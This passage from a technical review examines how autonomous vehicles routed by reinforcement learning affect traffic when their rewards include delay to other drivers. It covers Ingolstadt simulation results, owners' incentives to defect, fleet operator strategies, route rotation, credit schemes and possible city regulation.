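| Top 10% | 1.50% slower | 0.61% faster | 27% | 1.22 |
| Top 40% | 1.25% slower | 0.76% faster | 68% | 2.46 |
| Top 50% | 1.17% slower | 0.81% faster | 82% | 2.87 |
| All | 1.06% slower | 0.88% faster | 100% | 4.14 |

Rewarding the top 40% kept about two thirds of the benefit and reduced the number of simulations by about 40%. The percentages in the fourth column are rough because the standard deviations for the human drivers are 0.17 to 0.19, about the same as the difference between rewarding the top 40% and rewarding everyone.

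It is less certain that the ranking is worth the extra simulations. The top 10% helped the human drivers by 0.10 points more than a random 10% did, which is again within the spread. The ranking does pick out unusual vehicles, since the AVs in the top 10% ended up with slightly longer trips than before, while a random 10% kept most of their gain. But the sampled days take as many simulations as adding external cost to the rewards of another 80 AVs. The simulations needed to rank the vehicles and add external cost for the top 40% would be enough to add it for a random 60%. Psarou and colleagues tested random selection only at 10%, where it kept 10% of the benefit. If this proportion held for larger groups, a random 60% would keep 60%, not far below 68%.

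A designer could reuse one ranking for many experiments on the same network, because the 800,000 days cover all 1,035 vehicles and don't depend on the weight, the learning algorithm or the share of AVs. Ranking saves less on smaller networks. With 40% AVs in Provins, or about 209 vehicles, rewarding every AV takes 2.09 million reruns. Ranking the vehicles on 800,000 sampled days and rewarding only the top 40% would take 1.64 million, about 22% fewer.

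Selective rewarding also creates a mixture of selfish and considerate AVs, and the theory of such mixtures gives different answers for different networks. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) considers drivers who each choose one road from a set of parallel roads with linear travel times. If a fraction α of them are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, total travel time at equilibrium is at most

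(4 − 2α) / (3 − α)

times the optimum. This limit falls from 1.33 with no altruists to 1.23 with 40% and 1 with altruists only. On other networks, altruists can do harm, as in Brown's example, where selfish drivers fill the road that the altruists have left. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, looked for conditions that rule this out when each driver is a negligible share of traffic. On networks made of roads joined end to end or side by side, altruists never make total travel time worse than if everyone were selfish, provided that all drivers can use all routes and no part of the network can produce Braess' paradox.

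Ingolstadt does not meet these conditions, since its vehicles travel between 306 different pairs of points. Selfish AVs can move onto the roads that considerate AVs leave, but human drivers can't because their habits are fixed. When Psarou and colleagues rewarded only the top 10%, the selfish AVs gained 4.21%, compared with 3.74% when all AVs were selfish. Some of this difference may come from leaving the top 10% out of the average. Any gain the selfish AVs made this way did not cancel the benefit to others, because the average improvement for all vehicles rose with every increase in the share of rewarded AVs.

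### What the simulations hold fixed

Every day in these tests has the same vehicles, departure times, start and end points, and lists of routes. In Ingolstadt and Provins, only the route choices change, with human drivers choosing at random according to fixed probabilities. The AVs therefore train on the same morning 10,000 times. In a real town, roadworks, rain, holidays and new residents would change the traffic long before an AV had driven that many days. Neither real-network test of external cost varied the departure times, although doing so had been enough to make selfish AVs fail on the two-route network.

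Keeping human drivers' routes fixed may exaggerate both the benefit of considerate AVs and the harm from selfish ones. If AVs crowd onto a road, real drivers would eventually move away from it, so the 1.66% loss may be an overestimate. The size of both effects depends on how quickly people notice a change of a few seconds in a four-minute trip, and many would probably not notice it.

The comparison with the days before the AVs arrived doesn't show how much better traffic could get. Nobody has calculated the system optimum for Ingolstadt with these vehicles and routes, which would mean searching through 4¹⁰³⁵ combinations, so the overall gain of 0.88% could be most of what is possible or a small part of it. On the six networks where Sharon and colleagues simulated tolls, the possible saving was 2% to 5% of total travel time. But those simulations used a formula for each road and compared the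 optimum with an exact user equilibrium, whereas the drivers in Ingolstadt had only settled into habits.

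## Who bears the cost, and whether owners would accept it

An owner may have reason to refuse the reward even if it makes the average trip faster. Some AVs may not gain, and even if they all do, one of them might gain more by going back to the selfish reward. At the ten commuters' best split, the five on the direct road save 5 minutes each. The five on the bypass lose half a minute each, and any one of them could save 4.5 minutes by going back to the direct road. Once the software has settled on its routes, the same five commuters lose that half minute every morning.

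A single driver could also have taken advantage of the reduced congestion in the departure-time experiment of Tumer and colleagues. Agents that accounted for delay to others kept the popular slots "remarkably free of congestion", so a driver who ignored the agent and left in the middle slot, which everyone wanted, would probably have arrived on time. Tumer and colleagues expected drivers to notice that the suggested times improved on their usual ones, but acknowledged that nothing in their method stops a driver from gaining by ignoring the advice.

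### Which AVs lost time in Ingolstadt

To save computing time, some of the Ingolstadt runs in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* added external cost to the rewards of only some AVs, so considerate and selfish AVs shared the same streets. The table compares both groups' travel times at a social weight of 0.1 with travel times before the AVs arrived.

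| AVs with external cost in their reward | Those AVs | The other, selfish AVs |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 3.45% faster | 3.78% faster |
| Most influential 10% | 0.18% slower | 4.21% faster |
| Most influential 40% | 3.30% faster | 4.10% faster |
| Most influential 50% | 3.51% faster | 4.05% faster |

The considerate AVs did worse than the selfish ones in every run. The gap was widest for the most influential 10%, at about 11 seconds on a trip of average length. Part of that gap may exist because cars whose routes matter a great deal to others had less to gain in the first place. Running the same cars with selfish rewards and comparing the results would separate this effect from the effect of the considerate rewards.

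The random 10% give a fairer comparison because they differ from the rest only by chance. They gained 0.33 points less than the selfish AVs, which is under a second per trip and about half the standard deviation between runs. So at this weight, an ordinary AV loses little or no time by being considerate, but an influential one may lose much more.

Influential AVs may also do better when more of the others are considerate. When the top 40% had external cost in their rewards, they gained 3.30% on average. If the top 10% had still lost 0.18% in that run, the other 30% would have needed to gain about 4.5%, more than the selfish AVs gained.

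When every AV was considerate, even the average AV in Ingolstadt did not clearly gain, and four of the ten AVs in Saint-Arnoult had longer trips. Neither study tested whether a single AV would gain by going back to the selfish reward while the others kept theirs. The route changes suggested earlier for detecting bad equilibria would test this without extra simulations, because each simulation moves one AV to another route and SUMO reports that AV's travel time along with everyone else's.

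### Choosing a reward is also a game

Suppose each of the ten commuters owns an AV and chooses either a selfish reward for it or one with a β of 1. The AVs then learn their routes. AVs with a selfish reward always take the direct road. AVs with a β of 1 use that road only while it has fewer than five vehicles, and chance determines which ones do.

| Selfish AVs | Minutes for each selfish AV | Average minutes for the considerate AVs | Total minutes for all ten |
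|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 7.75 | 77.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 8.1 | 77.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.9 | 77.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10.5 | 77.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 10.5 | 80.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10.5 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 10 | – | 100 |

An owner does better with the selfish reward whatever the others choose. If the other nine choose the considerate reward, a selfish choice means a trip of 5 minutes instead of an average of 7.75. If the other nine choose the selfish reward, it means 10 minutes instead of 10.5. The owners therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to choose the selfish reward although all would expect shorter trips if everyone chose the considerate one.

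The first five owners to defect don't raise total travel time, because considerate AVs move to the bypass to make room for them. A city that tracked only the total would not notice the defections until the sixth, when every considerate AV would already be on the bypass.

The temptation is much weaker when the gain is under a second, as it was for the random 10% in Ingolstadt. Few people would reprogram a car for that. Many owners also couldn't, because the manufacturer or fleet operator would choose the reward.

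### When companies choose for a whole fleet

If companies own the ten commuters' AVs, and each assigns routes to minimise its own fleet's total travel time, each has a reason to count the delay its vehicles cause one another. Its own fleet both causes and suffers that delay.

| Owners | AVs on the direct road | Total minutes for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten owners with one AV each | 10 | 100 |
| Five companies with two AVs each | 9 | 91.5 |
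| Two companies with five AVs each | 7 | 80.5 |
| One company with all ten AVs | 5 | 77.5 |

Suppose two companies each have three AVs on the direct road. If one company sends a fourth, that AV takes 7 minutes and delays the company's other three by a minute each. This adds 10 minutes to the company's total travel time, less than the 10.5 the AV would take on the bypass, so the company sends it on the direct road. The rival's three AVs also lose a minute each, but the company has no reason to count that.

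A company that owned every AV would share the city's goal only if no one else were on the road. In the earlier example with five AVs and five human drivers, including the humans' delay in the AVs' rewards would save the humans a total of 15 minutes but add a total of 7.5 minutes to the company's trips.

Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, simulated fleets with different aims. In the simulation, 1,000 drivers chose between a short road with low capacity and a longer road with higher capacity. By the paper's travel-time formulas, both roads take 16.4 minutes at the user equilibrium. At the system optimum, 60% of drivers take the short road in 12.1 minutes and the rest take the long road in 18.8 minutes, for an average of 14.8 minutes.

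Human drivers learned from experience for 200 days. A central operator then took over some of the vehicles. Each day it predicted exactly how the remaining human drivers would divide among the routes, then assigned routes to its own vehicles. The effects depended on the fleet's aim and its share of traffic.

| Fleet's aim | Effect of a small fleet | Effect of a large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish: minimise its own travel time | Fleet gains, humans lose | Both gain, humans more |
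| Social: minimise everyone's travel time | Fleet loses, humans gain | Both gain if the fleet is very large |
| Altruistic: minimise the humans' travel time | Fleet loses, humans gain | Fleet loses heavily, humans gain |
| Malicious: maximise the humans' travel time | Fleet gains, humans lose | Both can lose as traffic swings between the roads |

A small selfish fleet can put all its vehicles on the short road, but a large one would jam that road for itself, so it sends some the long way round. The human drivers on the short road then benefit without giving anything up. With the default settings, fleets began splitting their vehicles between the two roads when they made up about a quarter of the traffic.

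Jamróz and colleagues then let drivers switch every day between driving themselves and joining the fleet. Malicious and "disruptive" fleets ended up with some of the largest market shares. Disruptive fleets also tried to slow human drivers, but gave some weight to their own travel time. Altruistic fleets had the smallest shares, and selfish fleets had slightly larger shares than social ones. A fleet can attract riders by slowing people who drive themselves, so competition for riders won't necessarily favour fleets that avoid delaying others.

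*Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) describes a fleet operator's routing strategy on two identical roads. Travel time on each road is 1 unit plus the fraction of drivers using it. Nine in ten drivers like autonomous vehicles and count time in one as 0.7 times its actual length, while the rest dislike them and count it as 1.3 times. Each day the operator tosses a coin to decide which road gets 90% of vehicles and which gets 10%. It always puts the riders who dislike autonomous vehicles on the emptier road.

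Their trip takes 1.1 units and feels like 1.43, while the others' trip takes 1.9 and feels like 1.33. Someone driving independently wouldn't know which road was jammed and would expect a trip of 1.5 units, so nobody leaves the fleet. The average trip takes 1.82 units, 21% longer than if the operator had split the vehicles evenly. The example only works if independent drivers can't find out about the jam before choosing a road, and they might see it on a live traffic map.

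### Taking turns on the slow route

The five commuters on the bypass might object less if they didn't have to take it every day. In *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair*, Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025) propose that an operator keep traffic at the system optimum every day but rotate the drivers. The ten commuters would alternate between the two roads and average 7.75 minutes each, so over any two days everyone would be better off than at the user equilibrium.

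Such a rotation always exists for drivers who share an origin and destination. If the drivers are listed in order and each moves down one place a day, with the last returning to the top, all will have had the same mix of routes after as many days as there are drivers. The operator can often shorten the rotation. In one example, groups of 4, 6 and 8 drivers take routes of 15, 14 and 9 minutes respectively. Because all three group sizes are even, drivers can move two places a day, and everyone averages 12 minutes after 9 days instead of 18.

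Hoffmann and colleagues worked out rotations for 2,078 pairs of origins and destinations in Barcelona. Half took 11 days or less, but 5% took more than 90 and the longest took 777. A simpler rule gives the next day's fastest routes to the drivers who have lost the most time so far. It doesn't always equalise trips exactly, but after ten days a measure of inequality based on squared time differences had fallen to 7% of its starting value. For 80% of the pairs, the fastest and slowest routes differed by less than a minute, so drivers on slower routes usually lost little time on any one day. Hoffmann and colleagues put the overall saving at only 3% of total travel time, though the totals they list imply about 2.3%.

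Rotation can't help everyone. In Barcelona, 17.5% of the origin-destination pairs had longer average trips at the system optimum than at the user equilibrium. Drivers on those pairs can only take turns with one another, so they are all worse off in the long run. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest searching for the best assignment that leaves no pair worse off, but leave the method for later work. Provins would be a hard case because hardly any two of its vehicles share an origin and destination.

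Rotation also doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. A commuter whose turn it is to take the bypass can still save 4.5 minutes by using the direct road. Hoffmann and colleagues define their equilibrium by comparing the rotation with a return to the user equilibrium, where everyone has stopped cooperating. A driver who stops cooperating alone faces a different choice, because the others are still keeping the direct road clear.

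Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that a driver could gain by deviating for a day, and mention monitoring drivers and expelling those who deviate. Expulsion is a weak threat here because an expelled commuter could take the direct road every morning, in 5 minutes if the operator adjusted the others' routes. The collapse of the whole scheme would be a stronger threat, since a commuter who deviated would save 4.5 minutes once and then lose 2.25 minutes a day on average. Anyone who expected to commute for more than two more days would have reason not to deviate if they believed that one defection would end the scheme, but few drivers in a large city would believe that.

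Jamróz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their work on market share. If riders value time in an AV and at the wheel equally, they write, system-optimal routing "is bound to fail" unless people believe that leaving would bring back the user equilibrium. Riders could accept longer trips if AVs were more comfortable than driving. A commuter who could always drive the direct road in 5 minutes would accept an average of 7.75 minutes in an AV only if each minute felt like less than about 0.65 of a minute at the wheel. Jamróz and colleagues expect this ratio to lie between 0.5 and 1 for most people, so some commuters would stay and others would leave.

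### Credits and shared losses

A fixed rotation doesn't account for how urgent a trip is. Psarou describes karma, a system in which people bid for a scarce resource in an artificial currency instead of money. Each morning, the five highest bidders among the ten commuters might take the direct road and transfer credits to the five on the bypass. Someone with an early meeting could save credits for that day, and a wealthy commuter would have no advantage.

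According to Psarou, earlier work that priced stretches of road this way achieved travel times similar to those under money tolls and was fairer to people on low incomes. Hoffmann and colleagues object that karma may not reach the system optimum, depending on how the designer tunes the auctions to the population. Bidding well is also difficult, and Psarou is studying agents that learn to bid for routes. Like a toll, karma works only if the authority can charge drivers or keep them out, because a driver who lost the auction would still prefer the direct road.

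Another method, D3C (Decentralised, Differentiable, Dynamic Compromise), lets agents learn how far to take one another's losses into account. In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues have each agent divide its loss, here its travel time, between itself and the others. The agent then learns from the share it kept plus whatever the others passed to it. Each agent's shares add up to one, so the method only redistributes losses. D3C adjusts the shares to bring the total loss at equilibrium closer to the best possible total, with a penalty for straying far from the original rewards.

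Kwon and colleagues tested it on a version of Braess' paradox with four drivers, in which a new link raises the average trip from 65 minutes to 80. If one driver leaves the link, its trip takes 85 minutes, but the other three save 10 minutes each. Suppose every driver keeps the same share of its own loss and divides the rest equally among the others. Leaving the link then reduces the total loss a driver bears if the share it keeps is below two thirds.

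Keeping the link empty requires a larger change. From the 65-minute arrangement, a driver who tries the link saves 15 minutes and delays two others by 10 minutes each. This remains attractive unless drivers keep less than about 31% of their own losses, which is close to the 25% each would keep if the four drivers divided losses equally. In terms of social weight, drivers must value one another's time more than three-quarters as much as their own (β > 0.75).

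In the experiments, agents that tried to reduce both travel time and inequality had a lower average travel time than agents that tried to reduce travel time alone. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the inequality term made learning more stable. If that also happened on larger networks, a designer could spread the burden more evenly without slowing traffic.

But loss-sharing changes only the rewards that the software learns from, and an owner whose agent takes the slow road still arrives late. An agent can choose where its own losses go, but it can't choose which losses it receives. Its owner therefore has the same reason to remove shared losses from the agent's reward as to remove external cost.

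### How many drivers have to cooperate

A city may not need everyone to cooperate. In the game between owners, total travel time stays at its minimum as long as at least five of the ten AVs are considerate. In *Traffic Optimization for a Mixture of Self-Interested and Compliant Agents* (2018), Sharon, Albert and colleagues calculated the smallest share of traffic that must follow assigned routes for a whole network to reach the system optimum.

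At the optimum, some drivers are already on their fastest route and will stay there without persuasion. Everyone else is on a slower route and must be compliant. The method finds the largest amount of traffic that can be selfish without disturbing the optimum, and the remainder is the compliant share.

| Network | Compliant share needed | Saving in total travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 13.0% | 3.8% |
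| Eastern Massachusetts | 19.7% | 3.0% |
| Anaheim | 19.8% | 1.8% |
| Chicago, simplified | 27.3% | 2.3% |
| Philadelphia | 49.6% | 3.4% |
| Chicago region | 53.3% | 5.1% |

The share tended to rise with the size of the network. Sharon and colleagues attribute this to the fact that drivers in larger networks use more routes at the optimum, and relatively few of those routes are the fastest for the drivers on them.

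These figures are minimums that assume well-chosen drivers. A random 13% of Sioux Falls traffic wouldn't be enough, because the compliant drivers must be travelling between the right places. These drivers would also always have a faster route available, so the scheme concentrates the extra travel time on them. If too few drivers comply to reach the optimum, finding the best routes for those who do is computationally intractable in general.

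Sharon and colleagues suggest paying drivers to sign up for a scheme that then charges tolls on their trips. The city could use their totals to estimate roughly how much to offer. After making up any time the compliant drivers lose, the net saving per compliant trip is about 1.2 minutes in Anaheim and 6 minutes in Sioux Falls. A modest payment could be worthwhile in Anaheim, but the saving would also have to cover the cost of running the scheme.

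### What a city could require

Each of the ten owners prefers to be selfish, but each would also expect a shorter trip if a rule made all ten considerate. If they took turns, every owner would gain from the rule. This is the usual argument for regulation, and it doesn't require owners to care about anyone else. The argument is weaker for travellers like those on the 17.5% of Barcelona pairs, who would lose even if everyone obeyed.

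According to Psarou's summary, the position paper *Collaboration Between the City and the Machine Learning Community is Crucial* calls for city authorities and researchers to evaluate and monitor the routing software that car companies deploy. It reports that selfish AVs learned poorly, which left travel times in Ingolstadt fluctuating. That is a good reason to test such software before it reaches the streets, but it doesn't show that a city would know what to demand instead.

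A rule that fixed the social weight could do harm, since raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increased total travel time in Ingolstadt. A city could instead require a company to show, in a simulator with the city's own traffic data, that its fleet would not slow human drivers by more than a set amount. With a limit of 1.5%, for example, the selfish AVs in Ingolstadt would have failed and the AVs with a weight of 0.1 would have passed. The company could meet the limit in whatever way cost it least.

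The city would also have to monitor the fleet after approval. Jamróz and colleagues suggest methods for detecting coordinated routing from traffic patterns, which could reveal a fleet deliberately jamming roads. Detecting one selfish AV among considerate ones would be much harder, because its route would look like any other driver's. Inspecting the software of a few fleet operators would be more practical than inspecting thousands of privately owned cars.
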